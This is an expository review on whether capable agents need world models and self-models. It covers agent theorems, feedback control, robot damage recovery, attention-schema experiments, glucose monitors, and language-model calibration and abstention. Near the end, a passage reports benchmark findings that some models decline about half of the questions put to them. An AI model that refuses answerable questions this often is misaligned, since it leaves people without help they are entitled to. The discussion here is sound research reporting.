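If *P* is 0.5, *n* is 51 and δ is 0.2, the bound is √(0.5/40), or about 0.11, so the estimate will lie between 0.39 and 0.61. In this example, the robot's choices narrow the range further. When *k* is 11, the left-light option has a 34.5% chance of success and the right-light option 65.5%, so a robot with a failure rate of 0.2 has to flash right. When *k* is 13, the chances are reversed and it has to flash left. It must switch at 12 or 13, so the estimate is 0.48 or 0.52.

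The bound tightens as goals get deeper, which is the clearest formal link between long tasks and internal models. Quadrupling *n* − 1 halves the bound. Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but on goals of depth 401, reveals its model as precisely as the robot above.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If climbing the hill had a 1% chance of killing the battery, the bound at depth 51 would be about 0.022, which is larger than the probability itself. The robot could therefore satisfy the theorem while behaving as if climbing never killed the battery, although this would probably happen at least once in 100 climbs.

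Richens and colleagues tested their method in a small simulated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then estimated the world's probabilities from the agents' choices. For goals with a depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 with the least training to 0.034 with the most. The method seems fairly robust, because it worked even though all the agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about failure rates. But the researchers had built the agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that an observer can extract an existing model, not that agents of other designs would develop one.

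### Why immediate goals require no model

The theorem doesn't apply to goals that an agent must achieve in a single step. Suppose the robot has to choose between two chargers and succeeds if the one it picks works. It needs to know which charger is more reliable, but it would make the same choice whether their chances of working were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. An observer who sees only the choice can't tell which numbers are right.

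Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on all such goals gives no information about the size of any probability. Their example is a world where every action has the same effects. No choice there is better than any other, so the same behaviour is optimal whether an outcome has a probability of 0, 1 or anything in between. An agent needs a model only when it has to weigh whole sequences of steps.

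"Long" in this theorem refers to the number of dependent subgoals, not the number of hours. A thermostat that runs for ten years keeps pursuing the same immediate goal, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has a model of the house. A robot that has to plan ten deliveries on one charge has a long goal in this sense, even if the deliveries take only 20 minutes in total.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, contrary to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. They are right if "model" means information that someone could recover from the agent's behaviour. But they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show the agent uses this information to plan. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem, because an observer could work out the probabilities from enough of its entries.

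Some of the theorem's assumptions also fit self-monitoring poorly, because an agent has most reason to watch its own condition when its mistakes are permanent and its abilities change. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. A mouse that starves can't recover, and a stranded robot can only if someone will fetch it. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed, but batteries wear out, so the probability of losing a bar on the hill would rise over the years.

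### Agents that see only part of what matters

The robot can't see its charge through its camera, so it doesn't meet the assumption that the agent observes the full state. Nayebi drops this assumption, allows agents that act partly at random, and requires good performance only on average, not on every goal.

His method is to turn predictions into bets. The agent bets on whether something will happen after a set series of actions, the actions then take place, and the agent succeeds if it bet correctly. If the event has probability *p*, its margin *m* is the distance between *p* and one half. Normalized regret is the agent's shortfall as a fraction of the best achievable success rate. For an agent that bets the wrong way with probability *w*,

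normalized regret = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

An event with an 80% chance has a margin of 0.3, which makes the multiplier 0.75. An agent that bets against it one time in ten succeeds 74% of the time instead of 80%, so its regret is 0.075.

Nayebi uses this formula in reverse to show that an agent with low regret can't often be wrong about clear cases. If its average regret is 0.03 and half of its bets have a margin of at least 0.3, its chance of betting the wrong way on those clear cases averages at most 8%. An agent this reliable must have some internal basis for telling likely events from unlikely ones.

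Simple bets don't reveal how likely the agent thinks an event is, since it should bet the same way at 60% and at 90%. Nayebi therefore adds a choice between betting on the event and taking a lottery with known odds. For the robot, the lotteries could be offers from ten couriers with known success rates of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If the robot's own chance of delivering the parcel is 80%, it should turn down the eight couriers with rates up to 75% and accept the other two. An observer can then estimate its chance as eight out of ten. With ten such offers and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05.

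An agent's alternatives therefore determine how precisely it must know its own chances. If the only courier succeeds half the time, the robot needs to know only whether it would do better than that. If it might meet any of the ten couriers, it needs a well-calibrated estimate of its own chance of success.

### What it costs to forget the battery

Nayebi's theorem about memory comes closest to showing that an agent must track its own state. It concerns two histories that end in the same observation but for which the best bets differ. Suppose the robot reads its charge as it leaves the depot, and the camera image at the junction is the same whatever the reading was. The robot has to bet on whether the long trip will succeed, and the chance of success is 0.8 if the reading was high and 0.2 if it was low.

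If the robot's memory doesn't keep the reading, it must bet on success with the same probability *q* in both cases. The best achievable success rate is 0.8 either way, so its normalized regret is

high reading: 1 − [0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*)] / 0.8 = 0.75(1 − *q*)

low reading: 1 − [0.2*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*)] / 0.8 = 0.75*q*

The two regrets average 0.375, whatever the value of *q*. For example, a robot that always bets on success has no regret after a high reading and a regret of 0.75 after a low one.

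| Betting strategy | Regret after a high reading | Regret after a low reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet on success | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Always bet on failure | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Toss a coin | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Remember the reading | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the general theorem, the probabilities lie at least γ above one half after one history and at least γ below it after the other. If *A* is the share of cases in which the agent confuses two such histories and the bet depends on the difference, then

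average regret ≥ *A* × 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

In the example γ is 0.3 and *A* is 1, which again gives 0.375. If only one bet in five depended on the charge, the lower bound would be 0.075. If every bet depended on the charge but the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, the lower bound would be about 0.09. If the long trip had a 90% chance of success after a high reading and 60% after a low one, forgetting the reading would not make the robot's bets any worse, because it should bet on success after either reading.

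An agent with low regret must therefore distinguish its internal states when those states change which action is best and its tasks test that difference. This is strictly necessary for any agent that fits the set-up, including one that acts at random or does badly on some tasks.

An agent with more varied tasks has to distinguish more of its own states. If a robot with a range of 40 km only ever decides whether to take a 12 km route, it only needs to remember whether its charge is above 30%. If it also has to decide about routes of 5, 25 and 35 km, the cut-offs are 12.5%, 30%, 62.5% and 87.5%, so its memory has to distinguish at least five levels of charge. With enough different routes, its memory has to track charge almost as finely as a battery gauge.

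### What the agent doesn't need

The theorem doesn't require the robot to have a gauge. Nayebi measures regret against the best bet that anyone could make from the same history. If the robot never had a reading or any other clue to its charge, nobody could do better from that history, so its regret would be zero however often it got stranded. An engineer who wanted fewer missed deliveries would still have reason to fit a gauge, but the theorem shows only that a capable agent must use the relevant information it receives, not that it must seek out more.

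The source of the information doesn't matter either. The robot could read a gauge, count kilometres since its last charge or receive a message from the dispatcher, since each would be part of its history. Nayebi proves a related result: if agents achieve almost no regret on the same tasks and remember only the distinctions those tasks require, their memories must be translations of one another. A robot with a gauge and a robot that counts kilometres could both store "enough for this route" or "not enough", in different codes.

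Neither robot needs introspection, the ability to report its charge, or privileged access, since an observer with the same record could work out the same thing. The bets do reveal a distinction in the robot's memory, but in ordinary work that distinction could affect only its steering.

The theorem doesn't distinguish facts about the agent from facts about the world either. If snow on the road lowered the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2, the calculation would be identical, and the robot would have to remember the snow. Nayebi also proves that an agent must keep track of which "regime" it is in when the regime reverses the best bet. He compares such variables to the bodily and emotional states that influence an animal's behaviour across many tasks. But a regime can also be a fact about the world, such as whether it is a public holiday. The mathematics requires a persistent variable, and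 whether that variable describes the agent depends on the example.

### Does a good world model include a good self-model?

Nayebi's paper doesn't claim that every capable agent needs a self-model. But he has argued separately that a good world model implies a good self-model, because an agent can't predict what happens next without predicting the effects of its own actions. If he is right, the theorems about world models would cover self-models too.

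The argument works for the robot on the hill because the robot's charge is one of the variables in the state, so an accurate world model has to include how climbing drains the battery. That part of the model is a self-model in the strict sense if the robot uses it to choose its actions. This conclusion is compatible with active inference, which assumes that agents have such models, whereas these theorems derive them from good performance.

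But a world model covers the agent's own condition only if that condition is one of the model's variables. A chess program with a perfect model of the rules can predict the position after any move it might make. That model contains nothing about how far ahead the program can calculate, how likely it is to blunder, or which move it will choose.

The bets in Nayebi's theorems have the same gap. The agent predicts what will follow a fixed series of actions, and those actions then take place exactly as specified. Its battery may run out partway through, but it can't forget a step or carry one out incorrectly. The theorems therefore apply more directly to an agent's resources than to its skill.

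We can partly close this gap by defining actions more broadly. "Try to repair this program" could be a single action that succeeds 30% of the time for a particular coding agent. An accurate model of that action includes a fact about the agent's ability. If the agent can also pass the job to colleagues with various success rates, it will incur regret unless it roughly knows its own rate. The argument then holds, but only because the agent's ability now affects which choice is best and the tasks test this. The memory theorem already required the same condition.

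Even with a perfect world model, an agent may not know whether it was to blame for a failure. Suppose each route succeeds half the time, and the robot fails on the long one. In one world, a hidden factor such as the wind makes both routes succeed or both fail each day, so the short route would have failed too. In another, the wind always blocks exactly one route, so the short route would have succeeded. Each action has the same chance of success in both worlds, and Nayebi uses a case with this structure to prove that such probabilities don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. To learn from its failure, the robot would also need to know how the wind affects the two routes.

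Varied tasks can force an agent to distinguish its own condition from its surroundings. The integrator stored a total of 7.5 both for a weak motor on a gentle slope and for a healthy motor on a steeper one. On those two slopes, that number is all the robot needs. Suppose the controller can't command a push above 10, and the next hill takes 5 km/h off the robot's speed. The healthy robot can hold its speed because it needs a push of 10, but the weak one can't because it needs 12.5. The robot's history may contain evidence of which motor it has, such as the push it needed to hold its speed on level ground, which is 5 for the healthy motor and 6.25 for the weak one. If so, a robot that remembers only the current total will make the same bet about the next hill in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

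## Can feedback or outside instruments take the place of a self-model?

The robot with the weak motor could avoid that mistake without remembering anything, by running the motor on level ground at the foot of the next hill to see how much push it needs. An agent that can check its own condition whenever it matters has little need to store a model of it, and an agent with a good dispatcher may not even need to check. Some roboticists and philosophers have argued that most competent behaviour works like this.

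### Looking instead of modelling

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) made the case by comparing two generations of mobile robots. Early robots such as Shakey and the Cart built an internal map of their surroundings, planned a path through it and then drove. They were extremely slow, even with the most powerful computers available and in rooms that engineers had specially prepared. The Cart failed when the sun moved, because the moving shadows caused errors in its estimate of its position.

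Brooks's robots had no central map, and he concluded that "the world is its own best model". He built them from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, which ran in parallel and linked sensors closely to motors. The robots checked their sensors continuously, so a chair that had been moved was no harder to deal with than one that had always been there.

The same approach can handle changes in the robot itself. Brooks required his robots to keep working when their sensors and motors drifted out of calibration. If a robot heading for a door has a weak left wheel, it veers left, the door shifts right in its view, and it turns right. It reaches the door without detecting that the wheel is weak.

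Brooks believed that this approach could eventually explain human intelligence too, though he called that an empirical question. He rejected a complete, central model of the world, but he never ruled out memory, and his robots could store information and use timers. A robot that remembers its last battery reading would therefore be consistent with both Brooks's view and the theorem that a capable agent must remember such things when its choices depend on them.

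### An engine that regulates itself

The philosopher Tim van Gelder found a purer example in the steam engine's Watt governor, which dates to 1787 (Leine, 2004, *The Watt Governor*). It is a spindle connected to the engine's shaft, with two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and the rising arms close a throttle valve, so less steam enters and the engine slows down. When the engine slows too much, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

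In 1995, van Gelder contrasted this device with an imaginary governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and then moves the valve. The real governor has no such steps. Its arms and the engine influence each other continuously, and van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the speed. He suggested that thinking might work the same way. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) summarized this idea as "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" and defended it as an open hypothesis.

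According to the psychologist François Tonneau, William Bechtel disagreed with his reading of the governor, replying that the arm angle does represent the engine's speed because the valve uses it as a stand-in for that speed. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, 2020) describes the governor in the language of active inference, as if it were predicting its inputs. As the title suggests, those predictions may belong only to the person describing the device.

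If the engine and governor together are the agent, the engine's speed is an internal state. The governor's arms carry a signal of the current speed, which guides the valve, so the agent monitors itself without forecasting anything. However this dispute is settled, the governor is a counterexample to the claim that every system needs a self-model to regulate itself well.

### Where feedback fails

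Feedback works badly when it arrives late. Suppose an engine should turn at 100 revolutions a minute but has been running 8 too fast for a few seconds. A controller that corrects the whole deviation every second will fix this in one step if its readings are current. If they are two seconds old, it keeps correcting an error it has already removed. After three seconds the engine is running 16 too slow, and after eight it is 32 too fast.

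An engineer could make the controller gentler. If it corrects only a tenth of the deviation each second, the swings disappear, but the error takes more than five seconds to halve. Alternatively, the controller could track the corrections that don't yet show in the readings and allow for them. It would then predict its present state from an old reading and its own recent actions, which is a small self-model. Thirst neurons do something similar when they respond to water that has not yet reached the blood.

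Feedback also corrects errors only after they happen, and some errors end the task. Once the delivery robot is stranded, it is too late to learn to save charge on that trip. A fixed safety margin would protect it, but a margin large enough for a 35 km route would also forbid a 5 km trip at 80% charge.

Some internal states have no detectable effect until it is too late to act on them, and good feedback can make this worse. The integrator, for example, hid the robot's weak motor by keeping its speed constant.

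### Two ways to walk on a broken leg

Damage is hard for a robot to handle because its old ways of moving stop working and nobody can list every possible fault in advance. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several models that could explain the result. It then made the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, so that the result would help rule some of them out.

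After 16 movements, the robot used its best model to invent a gait in simulation, then walked with it. When the researchers removed part of a leg, it revised its model in the same way and found a different gait. It found the right arrangement of its parts more often when it chose informative movements than when it chose at random, but still in fewer than half of the runs. It was also given a physics simulator and a description of its parts in advance, so it only had to discover how they fitted together.

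In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues had a six-legged robot adapt to damage without identifying what was broken. Before the damage, they simulated the robot's intact body for about two weeks of computing time and stored roughly 13,000 different gaits, each with a predicted speed. After the damage, the robot tried a promising gait, measured its actual speed and lowered the predicted speeds of similar gaits.

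For example, suppose the robot expects 0.30 metres per second from its best gait and gets 0.10. It then lowers its prediction for each other gait by the 0.20 shortfall multiplied by that gait's similarity to the tested one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A gait with a similarity of 0.9 drops from 0.29 to 0.11, while one with a similarity of 0.1 drops only from 0.25 to 0.23 and becomes the better one to try. The search stops once a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

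The robot recovered from five kinds of damage, including missing legs, usually in under two minutes. Its new gaits exceeded 0.15 metres per second, compared with about 0.24 for its standard gait before the damage. The same method worked for a robotic arm with 14 kinds of joint damage.

This is good evidence that a robot can recover without a diagnosis, but not that it can do without self-knowledge. The stored speeds came from a model of the robot's own body, and the robot revised them to predict what its damaged body could do. It had no representation of the fault itself, which would matter if its task changed. The robot couldn't work out from a list of gaits ranked by walking speed whether it could still climb stairs with a parcel, whereas a robot with a revised body model could at least simulate the climb.

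Both approaches have since advanced. In *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves* (2025), Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson had a robot learn its shape and movements from brief video of itself, then use what it learned to plan, detect damage and recover. *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks* (2025) describes a system that learns from video how each point on a robot responds to its motors. The system can control soft hands that are hard to describe with equations.

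*LocoFormer* (2025) instead trained one controller on a huge variety of simulated bodies. The controller uses a long record of recent movements to adapt to failed motors and to a robot it has never controlled. Nobody gave it an explicit body model, though its network may well have learned something equivalent. So robots can now acquire useful self-models easily, but they can also recover from damage without an explicit one.

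### Agents that can see where they are attending

None of these robot experiments compares the same learner with and without information about itself. *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) makes this comparison, using attention as the internal state. Michael Graziano's attention schema theory holds that a simplified model of attention helps the brain control its attention.

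Their agent played catch on a grid of 10 by 10 pixels. It had to move a paddle under a ball that fell for ten steps and could change direction on the way. Random noise covered the grid except inside a "spotlight" of 3 by 3 pixels, which the agent had to keep on the ball to see it clearly. A second grid, the attention schema, showed the spotlight's current position.

After 150,000 training games, agents with the second grid scored about 3.5 out of 5 for keeping the spotlight on the ball. Their score fell sharply when the researchers blanked that grid. A fairer comparison is with agents that trained without the grid from the start, which scored only about 0.4.

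These agents could in principle have found the spotlight by looking for the clear patch in the noise, but that is hard to do from a single image. A patch of nine pixels has about a 2% chance of containing no more than one black pixel by luck, and the grid has over 50 places for such a patch, so an image contains roughly one false spotlight on average. An agent could rule it out by comparing successive images, and Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network or more training might have been enough. Their result shows that the display was very useful to this learner, but it doesn't show that every learner needs one.

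The display was also closer to a battery gauge than to a full self-model, because it showed where attention was without predicting anything. Any predictions had to develop in the agent's network during training. The experimenters also supplied the display, so Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked whether an agent would make one for itself. They gave the agent a black square on a separate grid. The square started at the spotlight's position, but the agent could then move it independently of the spotlight.

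The agent learned to use the square to keep track of its attention. It scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking the ball, no worse than an agent with an exact display, while an agent trained for a similar time without the square scored −0.39. The square gave only a rough hint of the spotlight's position. A separate network identified the exact position 60% of the time from the image alone and 81% from the image and the square.

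Piefke and colleagues also varied the noise. Scrambling the square's movements did little harm when there was no noise, or when every pixel outside the spotlight was black. It did the most harm at intermediate levels, where the spotlight was hard to pick out. This fits Brooks's view rather well, since an agent can rely on looking when its own state is plainly visible and needs to keep track of it only when it isn't. But this agent had no memory of earlier images, so the square was also the only place it could store information. An agent with an ordinary memory might have needed the square less.

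Later experiments suggest a different benefit. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained image-recognition networks to predict their own attention as a side task. This didn't improve their image recognition, but it did help them judge whether a record of another network's attention was real or scrambled.

| Which network had learned to predict its own attention | Correct judgements |
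|---|---|
| Neither | 52.8% |
| Only the judge | 54.6% |
| Only the network being judged | 70.6% |
| Both | 80.9% |

Most of the gain came from networks becoming easier for others to read, rather than better at reading others. Pairs of networks with attention schemas also did better at colouring a picture together without overlapping. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) had already reported similar preliminary results in groups of agents.

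*Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, a 2026 position paper by Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, cites all four studies as showing that attention schemas consistently improve cooperation. This is a mistake, because the agents in the two catch experiments played alone. The studies show that tracking its own attention helps an agent when that attention is hard to control, and that predicting it may make the agent easier for others to work with. They don't show a general gain in competence.

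### When a device senses what the body no longer does

People with type 1 diabetes take insulin, and too much can push their blood glucose dangerously low. Usually they sweat, tremble or feel hungry in time to eat something. But repeated low episodes weaken these warnings, and some people stop noticing them. Each missed episode can then make the next one harder to notice.

In *Frequency of Severe Hypoglycemia in Patients With Type I Diabetes With Impaired Awareness of Hypoglycemia* (1994), Ann Gold, Kenneth MacLeod and Brian Frier followed 60 people for a year and counted episodes of low blood sugar so severe that the person needed someone else's help. Those with impaired awareness had 2.8 such episodes on average, compared with 0.5 for the others. People who lose their warning symptoms may differ in other ways, such as how long they have had diabetes, so the loss of warning might not explain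 the whole difference.

A continuous glucose monitor can replace the body's warning of low glucose. It measures glucose in the fluid under the skin every few minutes and sounds an alarm when the level is low. In the IN CONTROL trial, which Cornelis van Beers, Hans DeVries and colleagues published in 2016, 52 people with impaired awareness of low glucose spent 16 weeks with a monitor and 16 weeks using finger-prick tests. They had 14 severe episodes with the monitor and 34 without it, even though their own awareness did not improve.

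In the HypoCOMPaSS trial, which Stuart Little, Lalantha Leelarathna and colleagues reported in 2014, all 96 participants learned how to avoid low glucose and received frequent support. Severe episodes fell from 8.9 to 0.8 per person a year. Participants with continuous monitors did no better than those with finger-prick tests, though many did not wear their monitors all the time. Awareness improved somewhat in both groups. A finger-prick test is also an outside instrument, and occasional readings were apparently enough when people had good training and support.

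Some insulin pumps don't even require the person to respond. They stop delivering insulin when glucose falls below a threshold, and work much like Watt's governor, with a sensor, a threshold and a valve. In 2013, Trang Ly, Jennifer Nicholas and colleagues reported a trial of these pumps in 95 people with impaired awareness of low glucose. Moderate and severe episodes occurred at an adjusted rate of 9.5 per 100 patient-months with these pumps and 34.2 with ordinary ones. The two groups had very different rates before the trial, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

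A person who relies on a glucose monitor with a simple alarm uses only a current reading of their internal state, not a model of it. Forecasting becomes valuable because both the sensor and the remedy are slow. Suppose glucose is falling by 0.1 mmol/L a minute, the sensor lags by five minutes, and sugar takes 15 minutes to work. If the alarm sounds when the sensor reads 3.9, the true level is already 3.4, and it will fall to 1.9 before the sugar works, which is low enough to cause unconsciousness. An alarm that sounds when it predicts a reading of 3.9 in 20 minutes will sound when the true level is 5.4, and the level will fall no lower than 3.9.

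Many monitors make forecasts of this kind, so the person and the monitor together have a simple predictive model of the person's glucose, although the device makes the prediction. If the person also uses the forecast to decide whether it is safe to drive for an hour, the combined system has a self-model in the full sense. The trials show that such information need not come from the body or be stored in the brain, but no participant did well without any information.

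Relying on a device also creates a new need for self-knowledge. A sensor can come loose or its battery can run out, and someone who can't feel low glucose has no inner signal to check a false reading against. They need to know how far to trust the monitor, much as the delivery robot needed to know how accurate its gauge was.

### Building interoception into machines

Several researchers propose giving machines artificial interoception. In *INTERO*, presented at a workshop in December 2025, Maimon, Wald and colleagues set out a formal vocabulary that a robot could use to reason about its internal signals. These include physical signals, such as motor strain and temperature, and computational ones, such as how long a decision takes. They count an internal variable as interoceptive if the system monitors it and can use it to adjust its operation.

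By that standard, artificial interoception is already common. A laptop that slows its processor when it overheats has it, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock at a set voltage. The new part of the proposal is that the robot would reason about such signals, for example by postponing a task that would overheat it. Maimon and colleagues present first steps towards a vocabulary for this reasoning but no robot that does it, so they have no results showing whether it would work better than a few well-chosen thresholds.

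*Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) makes the bolder claim that language models that also process images need "internal embodiment", a persistent model of their own internal state, to reach human-level generalization and to behave well towards people. Most of its evidence is about humans. It also points out that current models fail to recognize a moving human figure drawn only as dots, and suggests that a body would help. But it reports that newer models have improved markedly at this without anything like hunger or temperature, which weakens the argument. It acknowledges that nobody has yet applied internal embodiment in the biological sense to such models.

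The working examples are much simpler. Researchers have trained simulated agents on the kind of reward that Keramati and Gutkin proposed, and the agents learn to look for "food" when their energy is low. In one experiment that Kadambi and colleagues describe, simulated agents helped one another only when their internal states were coupled, so that one agent's need affected the other. These results show that an internal signal can shape what an agent learns to pursue, but not that an agent needs such a signal to do a long job well, because its designers can instead give it a budget and a rule for when to stop.

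A software agent's harness can easily provide outside instruments, but a reading helps only if something acts on it. An insulin pump can stop delivery by itself, whereas a language model that receives a token count still has to work out whether the rest of its task will fit in the tokens it has left.

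## Do language models know what they know and what they can do?

A harness can count a model's remaining tokens, but it can't directly measure whether the model knows a fact or can repair a program. Either the model has to estimate this itself, or someone has to estimate it from the model's record. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that models could partly predict which questions they would answer correctly. Later studies mostly agree. Models usually predict better than chance which tasks they will complete, but they greatly overestimate their chances on hard tasks. Much of their predictive accuracy also seems to come from estimating how hard a task is for anyone, rather than for that particular model.

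### Three sources of confidence

Suppose a model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question. Researchers can measure its confidence in three ways:

- **Output probabilities.** Before producing a token, the model assigns a probability to every possible one, so researchers can see that it gave "B" 70%.
- **Stated confidence.** They can ask the model, which might write that it is 90% sure.
- **Probes.** They can record the model's hidden activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes the question, and train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the answer will be right.

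These three measures can give different results. The model has no direct access to its output probabilities while choosing its words, so a stated 90% is more generated text, which may or may not depend on the same internal signals. A probe can detect information that the model never uses. A successful probe therefore shows that the model carries a signal about its own success (grade 2), while stated confidence is a report (grade 4). To test whether the signal guides the model's behavior, researchers have to give the model a decision to make.

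### What chat training does to calibration

Developers train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that the later training worsens their calibration, even when it makes them more accurate.

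*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models are also calibrated over meanings. Across questions where 80% of a calibrated model's answers mean the same thing, however they are worded, that shared answer is right about 80% of the time. Even base models with under a billion parameters did well on this measure. Post-training and step-by-step reasoning could both break the calibration. On maths problems, base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. This is a bad sign for agents, which reason at length before almost every action.

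The chat format may contribute to models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier researchers had tested chat-trained models only in that format, so nobody knew how much it contributed. The paper reports that these models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies the same answer.

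### Saying "I don't know"

Scoring rules also encourage overconfidence. Adam Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". If a model can answer 60 out of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, it scores 64 on average by guessing and 60 by answering "I don't know", so training on such scores favours guessing. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, the average score with guessing falls to 28, while the score without guessing stays at 60.

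*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scores models in this second way. Its prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, tells models that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. The best model in the *AA-Omniscience* paper, Claude Opus 4.1, had a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. In Artificial Analysis' later results, GPT-6 Astra scored 44.

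In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong. So when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer roughly two-thirds of the time. Gemini 4 Argon does so only 4% of the time, but it is not among the top three on net score, which implies that it answers fewer than half the questions correctly.

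Models have therefore improved since 2025 partly by knowing more and partly by declining more questions. A low rate of wrong answers is not in itself evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can reach zero by declining every question. On the older version of the benchmark, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of its questions, and it warns that abstaining this often severely limits a model's usefulness.

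Training can make a model more or less willing to answer. According to *KARL* (2026), rewarding only correct answers eliminates abstention, while a reward that favours abstention too much can drive a model to decline every question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers, with a modest loss of correct ones. Developers can therefore set how sure a model must be before it answers. It is harder to train discrimination, the ability to tell which questions to decline.

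### What probes find before a model starts to write

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of success or failure before a model had written anything. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each question and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of those activations, on questions the model had got right and wrong.

For a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84. A classifier given only the words of the question scored 0.64, so the activations held usable information that was not easy to get from the wording. The probe's advantage was smaller on programming problems, and for one model the words alone predicted success slightly better.

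Lugoloobi and colleagues also used maths competition problems with data on how hard students had found them and how often each model solved them. Probes on the models' activations recovered difficulty for students very well (rank correlation 0.83 to 0.87), but the model's own success rate only moderately (0.40 to 0.64). The activations thus encode difficulty for people more clearly than difficulty for the model. Even so, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did.

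The signal weakened when a model reasoned for longer. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, accuracy rose from 86.6% at the low setting to 92.0% at the high one, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This makes sense if the outcome depends increasingly on the reasoning, which happens after the end of the question, where the probe is applied. But a non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information was still present but harder to extract.

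Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to one of five model settings. This matched the best setting's 92% accuracy on one maths benchmark at about 70% lower cost. A program outside the models read the probes' signal and chose the setting, so the experiment shows that the signal exists but doesn't show that a model uses it.

### Answering or delegating

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests whether models can use an internal signal of confidence, without asking them to state their confidence. In its Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate did on earlier questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right answers for the team as possible. If the model can use such a signal, it should pass the teammate the questions it got wrong when it took the same test alone.

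This resembles the sure bet in animal experiments, and the same objection applies. A model can learn that long questions about obscure topics are hard, just as a monkey can learn that hazy displays are hard. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for topic, length, human ratings of difficulty and, where possible, the model's own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer.

Many models were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong, but the correlation was weak, never exceeding about 0.3 (where 1 would be perfect) across 17 models and four sets of questions. It rose to almost 0.5 for the best model when Ackerman instead compared delegation with how widely the model's output probabilities were spread over the possible answers. That comparison is fairer because it doesn't penalize a model for following an unreliable signal. Newer models generally did better.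 Some models hardly delegated at all, even to a teammate with a perfect record, which may reflect habits from post-training rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

Delegating also helped less than these correlations might suggest. In an interim report on the same game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, eight of 11 models raised their accuracy by delegating on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short factual ones. Several models had a useful signal but lost its benefit by delegating too often or too rarely.

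Another of Ackerman's games comes closer to testing a self-model. A model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, but not what that answer was, and has to give a different one. To do this reliably, it must work out what it would have said. Recent models changed their answers more often than they did when told only that the earlier answer had been lost, but the effect was modest, and some models may simply have chosen more randomly.

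Even good confidence estimates may not improve decisions much. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol Pays Off*, asked the open model gpt-oss-120b how likely it was to solve competition maths problems. Its estimates were excellent, with an AUROC of 0.86 before it answered and 0.88 afterwards. They then used the earlier estimates to choose which problems would get a second stage of self-correction. This policy solved 78.0% of the problems, using 45,000 tokens per problem. Correcting every answer, without any confidence estimates, solved 78.5% using 47,600 tokens per problem, so the estimates saved only about 5% of the tokens.

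### Contracts that penalise failure

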